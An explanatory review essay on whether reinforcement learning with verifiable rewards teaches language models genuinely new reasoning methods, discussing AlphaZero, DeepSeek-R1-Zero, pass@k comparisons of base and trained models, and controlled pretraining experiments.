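The belief that reinforcement creates new methods rests on how it differs from imitation. A model that learns from written solutions can learn only what people or other models have written down, whereas one that makes its own attempts and gets a score for each can keep whatever works, including methods that nobody has demonstrated.

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that training a model to copy human reasoning caps its performance at the level of the examples and keeps it from exploring better ways of reasoning that people don't use. The paper also argues that human solutions are poor training material because they often leave out the points where the writer reflected or checked a result. It predicts that models trained by trial and error will surpass people wherever a program can reliably check the result, however hard people find the task.

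### What AlphaZero had that language models lack

The usual example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It was given only the rules and started with random moves. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in each. It trained on no human games, so everything it learned about openings, sacrifices and endgames came from its own play.

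Board games suit this kind of learning unusually well. A computer can simulate a game perfectly from its rules with very little computation, and the final position shows who won. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero needed about 44 million games of chess, played in about nine hours, to beat Stockfish, then the best chess program. A typical chess position allows only a few dozen moves, so even two players who move at random will finish a game, and sometimes one of them wins. AlphaZero's opponent improved along with it, which kept the results uncertain and therefore informative. Every move also supplied a training target, much as every token does in imitation. Before each move, AlphaZero searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess, and training moved the network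 towards that choice.

Some language tasks share one of these features, since a program can check the result. But random text practically never solves a problem. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular ten-token answer at random is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The problems also don't get harder as the model improves, so developers have to keep supplying new ones. Some checks are slow. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement on a large scale for software engineering when it built R1 because each evaluation took too long. Tasks such as writing have no reliable automatic check.

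The same AlphaZero design learned all three games, but a network trained on chess can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. AlphaZero therefore shows that rewards alone can build deep knowledge of one game from nothing, but not that skills learned this way carry over to other tasks. Developers hope for such carry-over when they train language models on mathematics and code.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

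DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the closest well-known counterpart to AlphaZero among language models, because its developers applied RLVR to a base model without any SFT. They wanted to see what the model would develop by itself, so the prompt only told it to write its reasoning and then the answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. This came to about 5.3 million attempts, roughly an eighth of the number of chess games AlphaZero played.

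R1-Zero's average score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. A version of the base model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on a few thousand readable solutions scored 59.0%, and reinforcement then raised its score to 74.0%. The finished R1, after all its stages of imitation and reinforcement, reached 79.8%, barely more than R1-Zero. R1-Zero did better than R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%) but much worse in programming contests (a rating of 1,444 against 2,029). So a model can become very good at competition mathematics without a separate stage of worked solutions, though such a stage may help with other tasks.

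R1-Zero's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. The developers report that it increasingly checked its results, reflected on earlier steps and tried alternative approaches. In what they call an "aha moment", an intermediate version stopped while solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back over its steps. Its use of "wait" in such reflections rose suddenly during training. The developers stress that nobody taught it to do this, and they regard it as a sign that a model with the right incentives will develop advanced strategies by itself.

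The growth in length is weaker evidence than it seems. Both the length and the score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also identifies a bias in GRPO that can make incorrect responses progressively longer. The standard algorithm averages over the tokens of a rollout, so a failed attempt with an advantage of −0.58 pushes down each token a tenth as much if it has 10,000 tokens as if it has 1,000. The bias can't explain the higher scores, but it means longer responses don't necessarily contain more useful reasoning.

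### Checking and backtracking before reinforcement

An obvious objection is that the base model could already reflect and check its work, and DeepSeek largely concedes this in an appendix. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek says exposed the base model to a significant volume of reasoning. The data also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it didn't add them deliberately. On this view, the base model produces plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement picks out and improves the good ones. *SkillFactory* (2025) similarly describes reinforcement with sparse rewards as bringing out behaviours latent in the base model.

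Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much such behaviours matter. They trained two 3-billion-parameter base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called Countdown. The player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle needs very little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

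Both models started at a similar, low level and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement. Qwen improved sharply from about step 30 and reached about 60%, while Llama ended at about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to count four behaviours in the responses:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
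- working backwards from the target

The Qwen base model showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before any reinforcement. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on various texts before repeating the reinforcement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the Countdown solutions with the desired behaviours. For the mathematical texts, the researchers chose web documents with many or few of the behaviours, and a larger Qwen model rewrote them all in the same format.

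| Llama's training before reinforcement | Result on Countdown after reinforcement |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty chains of thought | About 30–35% |
| Chains of placeholder tokens, as long as real solutions | About 30–35% |
| Countdown solutions showing all four behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| The same, but only solutions with wrong answers | Same as with correct solutions |
| Mathematical texts rich in the behaviours (8.3 million tokens) | Comparable to Qwen |
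| Mathematical texts with few of them (8.3 million tokens) | Limited improvement |

The runs with wrong solutions are the most informative because Llama couldn't have learned correct answers from them. It could still learn to check a result and try something else when it failed, and reinforcement then built on these habits. The placeholder runs rule out the simpler explanation that Llama only needed to get used to writing longer responses.

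For this puzzle, imitation supplied the behaviours that reinforcement needed. The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts. When Llama had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two. Qwen also changed how it checked answers. It first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", and later simply tried candidate solutions until one worked.

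But the experiment can't show that reinforcement never produces such behaviours. Llama had 250 training steps with four attempts per problem, while R1-Zero, a far larger model, had 10,400 steps with sixteen attempts. A behaviour that appears once in ten thousand attempts could easily be missing from a short run but become common in a long one.

### Learning parity from rare demonstrations

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) explain theoretically how reinforcement can make such a difference when the training text already contains the method. They study a task called parity, in which the input is a row of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. For example, the answer for −1, +1, +1, −1, −1 is −1.

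The training text mixes short demonstrations, which give only the answer, with long ones, which also give the running product after each bit (here −1, −1, −1, +1, −1). Learning from the long ones is easy because each step only multiplies the previous result by one more bit. Learning from the short ones is extremely hard. Flipping any single bit flips the answer, so a rule that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing, and training has no partial progress to build on. Researchers believe the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits.

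Let p be the share of long demonstrations. Next-token training teaches the model to reproduce this mixture. It writes a long solution with probability p and gets it right, and otherwise it guesses and is right half the time:

accuracy when sampling = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

With p at 0.25, this comes to 62.5%. The result is worse with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. A long solution starts by copying the first bit, and a short answer equals the first bit half the time, so the most probable first token is always the first bit. The model then has to continue or stop:

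P(continue) = 2p/(1 + p)  P(stop) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

If p is below one third, stopping is more probable. The model then gives the first bit as its answer, which is right only half the time. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in small transformers, the type of network used for language models. With 50 bits and p at 0.25, a transformer was still guessing after about 12.8 million examples. The network was large enough to represent the task, but learning it through next-token prediction would have taken an impractical number of examples.

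When the researchers switched to reinforcement after 20,000 training steps, the model's accuracy rose to 100% almost at once, and its answers grew from one token to fifty. The reason is that long solutions are always correct and short ones only half the time. If training keeps only the correct attempts, the share of long ones becomes

new p = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long solution in every round. A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round, which is above the threshold. A share of 1% takes six rounds to pass the threshold, and a share of one in a million takes nineteen. Solutions grow longer here because longer ones are more often right, even though length itself is not rewarded.

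The researchers prove this for a simplified model built from linear predictors, with a reward that checks every step. Their theorem requires that the share of long demonstrations doesn't shrink exponentially as the number of bits, d, grows. For 50 bits, a share of 1/d² is one in 2,500. An exponentially small share such as 2⁻ᵈ is about one in 10¹⁵, too small for any realistic amount of text to contain an example. If the condition holds, next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learns parity in a number of training steps that grows only as a power of d. The model also needs enough time to learn from the long demonstrations before reinforcement begins. In runs where reinforcement began too early, the answers sometimes became longer without becoming reliable.

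Similar patterns appeared in less artificial tasks. Reinforcement could raise a model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers from about 0% to 100%. The team also fine-tuned a Llama model on school word problems, keeping the worked steps in only 5% of the examples. With SFT, accuracy levelled off below what the model reached when every example included worked steps, while reinforcement quickly matched that level and then exceeded it. By then the solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers suspect that the model was drawing on its pretraining.

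The parity result supports the claim that reinforcement can achieve what next-token prediction can't achieve with reasonable resources. But the model had already learned the procedure from text and used it in a quarter of its attempts. Even without reinforcement, the most common of 101 sampled answers would be correct more than 99% of the time. Reinforcement made the model use the procedure consistently, which fits Byrnes's account. The theorem also assumes that correct demonstrations exist, so it doesn't establish whether reinforcement can find a method that nobody has written down. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this assumption natural for internet-scale text, even for the hardest tasks.

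### The case for starting with rewards

Perhaps today's models rarely find new methods because reinforcement comes too late. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that next-token prediction steers a model into a way of reasoning that later reinforcement can't easily undo. Most text gives results without the reasoning behind them, just as the record of a Go game lists the moves but not the reasons. A model can predict such text fairly well from superficial patterns, so its reasoning stays tied to the forms in which it saw the problems. For example, many models told to write Python with positions counted from 1 still count from 0, as Python normally does. Han and colleagues also found that the models they tested mostly failed at simple tasks in unusual programming languages.

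Their main analogy is with AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it learned from rewards. AlphaZero surpassed it, but the two programs differed in other ways too, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9 × 9 Go board. One program learned from rewards alone. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players and then learned from rewards, with a penalty for departing from the imitated play. The program that learned from rewards alone won every game against one that had only imitated. Against the programs that did both, it won 66% of games when their penalty was weak and 92% when it was strong.

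These results reflect the penalty more than they reflect imitation. Han and colleagues accept that both approaches could end up with the same play if there were no penalty and training were unlimited. They argue that language models need the penalty because they would otherwise drift into gibberish that still earns rewards. But the penalty in R1-Zero's training had a coefficient of only 0.001, compared with 0.1 and 0.5 in the Go experiment, and the Olmo team used no penalty. The coefficients aren't directly comparable, but RLVR clearly can work with little or no penalty.

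They also tested a language model, Qwen 1.5B, on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles to a given one. The base model answered 89% of the test questions correctly. Reinforcement alone raised this to 93%, whereas SFT followed by reinforcement lowered it to 80%, even though the model answered every training question correctly. However, the SFT examples contained only the answers, so the model learned to answer without writing out any steps, and the later reinforcement had no reasoning to improve. The experiment is good evidence against training on bare answers, but it doesn't test imitation of worked solutions.

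Han and colleagues know that a language model can't start by learning from rewards in ordinary language, because random text almost never earns one. They therefore propose starting with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols, such as logic games with randomly generated rules. Once a model has learned to reason on these tasks, developers would gradually add more symbols and then transfer the middle layers of the network to a language model. They would also keep knowledge in a separate memory and let the model reason over only a little text at a time, so that it couldn't rely on accidental patterns in long passages.

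Han and colleagues didn't train a language model this way, so the proposal remains untested. As indirect support, they note that developers commonly train models on code before natural language, and that code gives models a foundation in logic. But models learn from code by next-token prediction, as they did from the abstract data in *Procedural Pretraining*. This suggests that skills from artificial data can carry over to language, but not that models have to acquire them through rewards. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such training could become too expensive for large models, and that badly chosen tasks could be as limiting as human text.

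### Twenty steps and the meaning of "new"

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new method. In the example of a 20-step task, reinforcement raised the success rate of each step from 10% to 95%, and of the whole task from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%. At a billion attempts per second, the base model would need about 3,000 years on average to succeed once. Supporters of the reinforcement view can reasonably say the trained model has a new ability, and *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, claims that long reinforcement finds solutions entirely absent from the base model. Byrnes replies that such training only makes an old ability more reliable.

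RLVR couldn't make this improvement by training on the full task alone, since no rollout would succeed. It would need shorter problems that use the same steps. On a two-step problem the base model succeeds 1% of the time, so a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success 47% of the time. Once each step succeeds half the time, the model solves five-step problems often enough to learn from them. At 80% per step, about half of all groups contain a success on the full 20-step task. Reinforcement can therefore make a model solve problems that the base model would practically never solve, as long as the developer supplies easier ones during training.

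Byrnes's standard seems too strict when applied to AlphaZero. With 30 legal moves, a random player finds a particular good move about 3% of the time. AlphaZero also learned by making good moves more probable, yet nobody would describe its chess as more reliable random play. But the random player's 3% reflects only the number of legal moves, whereas a language model that writes the right algebraic step 10% of the time has already learned by imitation to pick it out from an enormous number of possible texts.

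Even so, the 10% could have two explanations. The model may know which step comes next but often carry it out wrongly, in which case reinforcement makes it more careful. Or it may know ten possible steps and choose among them at random, in which case reinforcement teaches it a rule for choosing. Byrnes allows for the second possibility, since he thinks RLVR mainly teaches models when to use the methods they know, but he doesn't count such a rule as a new method. Others would, because proofs and algorithms are often original in how they combine familiar steps. Success rates can't settle which definition is better, but researchers who control the training text can test whether reinforcement teaches combinations that the text lacked.

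## Whether the base model could already solve the problems

People can disagree about what counts as a new method and still agree on a simpler test, which is whether RLVR lets a model solve any problem that its base model can't. Researchers test this by comparing the two models' pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, pass@k measures reliability, while with hundreds it measures reach, meaning which problems a model can solve at all. RLVR has added reliability but not reach if the base model eventually solves everything that the trained model solves, whereas it has extended the model's reach if the trained model stays ahead however many attempts both get.

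### Base models catch up after many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a wide range of open models, and much of the later work responds to their results. For mathematics, they took models that other groups had trained with RLVR directly from a base model. Most started from Qwen2.5 (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters) or Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and had learned from school and competition problems with a reward for correct answers only. The researchers also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had especially strong AIME scores. They used six benchmarks, allowing up to 128 attempts per problem on most and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and another small competition set. Base and trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling temperature.

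With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO were nearly 30% ahead of their base models with one attempt but fell behind as k increased.

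The same happened in programming and in geometry problems with pictures. But the programming models didn't strictly start from base models. One started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, and the strongest, DeepCoder-14B, started from a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Those comparisons show what RLVR adds to a model already trained by imitation, and developers mostly use RLVR on such models.

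The success rates for individual problems explain the crossing. RLVR increased the number of problems that a model almost always solved and reduced the number that it solved in 10% or 20% of its attempts, but it also increased the number that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Solving that one problem could easily be luck, but researchers need lists of the problems each model solved to tell whether RLVR adds anything, because an average can hide a few new solutions if more are lost.

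Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They held back another 821 for testing and used 500 problems from MATH as a second test. The table gives their results for GRPO as percentages of problems solved.

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
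|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, RLVR had more than doubled the single-attempt scores and left pass@256 almost unchanged, though slightly higher than the base model's on MATH500. One of the five other algorithms compared, Reinforce++, beat the base model on the held-out Omni-MATH problems by 0.6 points, or about five problems. So the claim that base models always score higher at large k is a little too strong for these runs, where the base and trained models were roughly tied early in training.

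The trained model fell behind the base model only as training continued. By step 450, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 held-out problems. Between steps 150 and 450, its reliability (pass@1) rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones. The model was apparently adapting to its 2,000 training problems, and training on a larger and more varied set might not narrow the range of problems it can solve as much.

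Changing the settings didn't reverse the result. With 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8, the trained model did somewhat better at large k but still did worse than the base model. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This is odd, since one would expect a model kept close to its base to retain more of the base model's ability to solve a wide range of problems.

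Yue and colleagues suspect that pretraining both makes RLVR possible and limits it. Without pretraining, a model would never earn a reward. But attempts that differ greatly from what the model learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense and fail, so training pushes the model back towards familiar solutions. The researchers don't claim that this limit is permanent. They tested the open RLVR methods of early 2025, in which a model writes one answer and gets one score, and think that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment could change the results.

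### Whether the solutions are the same too

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways. To see whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is the pretraining loss in another form:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and a lower value means better prediction. Yue and colleagues generated 16 responses to each of two AIME problems with the 7-billion-parameter base model and another 16 with its RLVR-trained version, then calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's most predictable responses. The researchers conclude that the trained model follows reasoning paths that the base model already has.

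Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens is a poor way to detect a new idea. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on one step that has a probability of one in a million under the base model. That step multiplies the perplexity by only 1.014, the thousandth root of a million. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary, although the base model would almost never write that solution. The perplexity test shows that RLVR kept the model's way of writing, but the pass@k results are better evidence about what the model can solve.

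Distillation did expand the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. It solved many more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested, while Oat-Zero, trained from the same base model with RLVR, did not. This is evidence against the view that only reinforcement can take a model beyond its starting point. But it doesn't show that the methods originally came from imitation, because R1 is a much larger model that had itself been trained with reinforcement.

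*Ring-Zero* (2026) makes this mixture easier to see. It applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion parameters, without SFT beforehand, and then fine-tuned a base model about a tenth of the size on the resulting solutions. The smaller model scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.2% when it was trained with RLVR instead. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't measure reach. But they show that a small model can gain more from imitating a large model trained with RLVR than from going through RLVR.

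A check by Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, supports Yue's result on a small scale. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and looked for problems in GSM8K, the set of school word problems, that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token and that the RLVR-trained version got right. There were 29. They then sampled 64 attempts at each from the base model:

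| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could solve all 29 problems and succeeded in almost a quarter of its attempts, so they weren't especially hard for it. The check shows that a change from wrong to right in a single attempt isn't necessarily a new ability, but it doesn't test problems that a base model finds really hard.

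### Longer training and harder problems

Nvidia's *ProRL* makes the best-known claim that RLVR can extend a model's reach, and attributes this to much longer training. Du and colleagues also found that stopping early can be misleading. When they restarted a small Qwen model from an apparent plateau and trained it for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when answers were scored without regard to format. The model did get better at mathematics, but it may only have become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

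*Ring-Zero* measured reach during a long training run of a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The developers infer that RLVR first discovers new ways of reasoning and later makes the model use them consistently. If so, researchers could come to opposite conclusions depending on when they measure. But Yue and colleagues saw no early rise in their 7-billion-parameter model, whose reach on Omni-MATH had already fallen slightly by the first checkpoint. Size may partly explain the difference, since a larger base model has learned more that RLVR can draw on.

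Some of the early rise may come from changes in formatting, since a base model often leaves its answer unfinished or in the wrong format. Du and colleagues found that these changes come first in RLVR, well before most of the improvement in reasoning. *Ring-Zero* describes the new patterns as dormant in the base model, and calls the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement can't exceed.

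Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend reach deliberately. Ordinary RLVR ignores exactly those problems that lie beyond the model's reach, since GRPO learns nothing when every rollout fails. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, three times over, and the researchers record how many attempts it needs before its first success.
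2. They pick ten problems that the model solves only after a little more than 32 attempts and ten that lie just beyond 256. They then fine-tune the model on a few solutions to these, written by a teacher.
3. They apply GRPO to a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but also enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

After three rounds, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 that was 9.8 points higher than that of the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue's results.

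So the boundary can move, but reinforcement didn't move it alone. The second step is a small amount of distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve. However, twenty problems per round can't cover everything that the models later learned to solve. Most likely, the teacher's solutions made some rewards possible on hard problems, and reinforcement then produced most of the improvement. This resembles the Countdown experiment, in which a little imitation gave Llama the habits that reinforcement then strengthened. Comparing these models with others that get the same few solutions but no reinforcement afterwards would show how much each step contributes.

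### What pass@k can miss

All these results depend on pass@k, and one weakness of this measure is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Base models could benefit more from this than trained ones, because their answers vary more.

Yue and colleagues tested whether guessing could explain the results. They removed the AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without writing out any reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the curves still followed a similar pattern. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had solved seven of these and had at least one sound solution for five, with one other case unclear. The trained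 model had solved six and had a sound solution for four. On GSM8K, the base model had a sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore accounts for some successes, but it doesn't seem to explain why the base models overtook the trained ones. Programming results support this conclusion, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

More fundamentally, no number of failures can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. Suppose the base model's rate is one in 10,000, which gives it only a 10% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If RLVR raises the rate to 5%, the trained model will almost certainly solve it within 128. The problem would then look like one that only the trained model can solve, although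 the base model could already solve it occasionally.

An equally fair objection from the other side is that random typing would solve everything given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. That limit is sensible, but it is a choice, and any statement about what a model "can" solve depends on it. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody knows which one. A base model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is of some use to a programmer who can run tests, but of almost none to someone who needs a single answer to a question that can't be checked automatically.

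The limit matters more for long tasks. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, RLVR would raise pass@k from practically zero to nearly 100% just by making each step more reliable.

Reduced variety can have the reverse effect, making a model seem to have lost an ability it still has. For example, a base model might use algebra in 60% of its attempts at geometry problems and a drawing in the other 40%. Algebra works more often, so RLVR raises its share to 99.9%. The trained model then has only a 12% chance of using a drawing at least once in 128 attempts, so its pass@128 falls sharply on the few problems that can only be solved with one. But the model may still be able to use a drawing, and a hint in the prompt might be enough to bring the method back.

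To test for this effect, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. On one competition set, this meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model improved slightly at large k but remained behind the base model. They conclude that reduced variety explains only part of the loss. This isn't quite a test of lost knowledge, because a higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more probable, including the bad ones, and doesn't specifically revive a method the model has stopped using.

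### Controlling what pretraining contains

Tests on existing models are also limited because outsiders rarely know what the base model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this limitation in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial problems.

A program first generates a network of quantities, each calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It then turns the network into a story about animals in zoos, schools in different cities or films at festivals. For example, a problem might give the number of schools of various kinds in three cities and ask for a missing one. A problem's depth is the number of operations it requires, and the researchers can change the story while keeping the calculation the same. Since the program has every correct step,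 it can also check the reasoning. An attempt counts as correct only if the model derives every quantity from the right earlier ones and gets every value and the final answer right, so a lucky guess at the answer doesn't count.

After training on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, the 100-million-parameter models could solve nearly all problems of this kind within 128 attempts. They could solve some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then trained them with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

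On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, the result depended on the training problems. When these had 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points, both on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had trained on. When the training problems were too easy or far too hard, the reward soon stopped rising. RLVR therefore expanded the range of problems the model could solve only when pretraining had left some it couldn't yet solve and the training problems lay at what the researchers call the edge of competence, where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

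Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that reinforcement learning didn't enable models to solve problems the base model couldn't. *ProRL* and similar studies reported that it did, on artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers and that base models do badly on.

This explanation doesn't account for all the results. Within the pretraining range, pass@128 was already close to 100%, so RLVR couldn't have raised it much. MATH500 had the same ceiling in Yue's experiment, but Omni-MATH did not. The base model solved only a tenth of the Omni-MATH problems at the first attempt and about two thirds within 256 attempts, which left room to improve and put many of the problems at the edge of its competence. Both conditions therefore seem to have held, but RLVR still didn't extend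 the model's reach.

The difference may lie in what harder problems require. An unsolved olympiad problem may need an idea that the model doesn't have. A longer problem in the artificial set needs only more of the same four operations, so greater reliability alone could produce much of the result. Suppose RLVR raises a model's accuracy on each operation from 70% to 90%.

| Operations in the problem | pass@128 at 70% per operation | pass@128 at 90% per operation |
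|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 10% | Nearly 100% |

Reach grows greatly for the longer problems and hardly changes for the shorter ones, although the model has learned no new procedure. Real models also fail in other ways, such as losing track of which quantity depends on which, and learning to keep track of longer chains might count as a new skill. But the gains on longer problems alone don't show that RLVR taught a new skill.

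### What RLVR needs from earlier training

The experiments with different stories are harder to explain by reliability alone. Pretraining included zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations, but only school problems with two operations. RLVR then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths. When school problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining text, the models failed to learn the long school problems. When they made up 1%, the models learned even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. These models had learned long calculations from the zoo problems and the school vocabulary from the short school problems, and RLVR taught them to use the two together.

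When school problems made up 1% of the pretraining text, RLVR had to include some too for the model to improve much on them. Practising almost only on zoo problems did little for school problems, but once a tenth of the practice problems were about schools, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points. In another version, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pretraining text but included every length. RLVR on zoo problems alone then substantially improved performance on school problems. The kind of school problems in the pretraining text can therefore matter more than the amount.

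Zhang and colleagues also compared the structure of the models' correct solutions with the zoo problems. Most structures were familiar on short school problems, but more were new on longer ones. They take this as a sign that the models created something, but a correct solution has to follow the structure of the problem. The comparison shows that the models could generalise to unfamiliar structures, but not that they found a new way of solving problems.

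The researchers also varied the share of harder problems, those near the top of the pretraining range, in the pretraining data. A larger share always led to a better final model, but RLVR added most when the share was moderate. At 20%, RLVR raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It added less at lower shares because the model had too little to build on, and at higher shares because the model had already learned much of what it could gain from RLVR.

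Zhang and colleagues tested whether a given amount of computing is better used for RLVR or for mid-training on the same kind of problems. They estimate that one RLVR problem with six rollouts takes as much computing as imitating about 20,000 tokens. With total computing held equal, they compared mid-training alone, RLVR alone and three mixtures, all using mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. For single attempts at problems of that length, the best mixture used only 20% of the computing for RLVR. For longer problems, using 80% for RLVR worked better, and combining the two stages beat RLVR alone by 10.8 points.

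However, that advantage depended on the amount of compute. With compute equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, RLVR alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. So mid-training looks like a compute-efficient way to bring a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, but in this simple world a model with enough compute could get there by reinforcement alone. That is harder in real mathematics, because reinforcement can't easily supply a missing definition or theorem.

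### Mathematics and logic puzzles respond differently

If RLVR mainly brings out abilities in subjects that pretraining covers well, practice in one such subject might help in another, but a subject that pretraining neglects should need its own practice. A study by Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues, described in MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), found this pattern. The researchers assembled 92,000 automatically checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each subject separately, and on all six subjects together.

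Training on mathematics, programming or science also made models better at the other two. Models improved at other subjects only when the training included problems from those subjects. For example, training on mathematics didn't help with logic puzzles, and training on logic puzzles didn't help with tables. Training only on hard mathematics made models better at mathematics but worse at easier tasks in other subjects.

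The researchers also ran a pass@k test on a logic puzzle and found that the trained models solved more than their base models could, unlike in Yue's tests on mathematics. The smaller model stopped improving after about 32 attempts, while the larger one was still improving at 256. MBZUAI attributes this difference to the larger model's stronger base model, which may find new solutions more easily. It also fits the early rise in reach that *Ring-Zero* reported for a far larger model.

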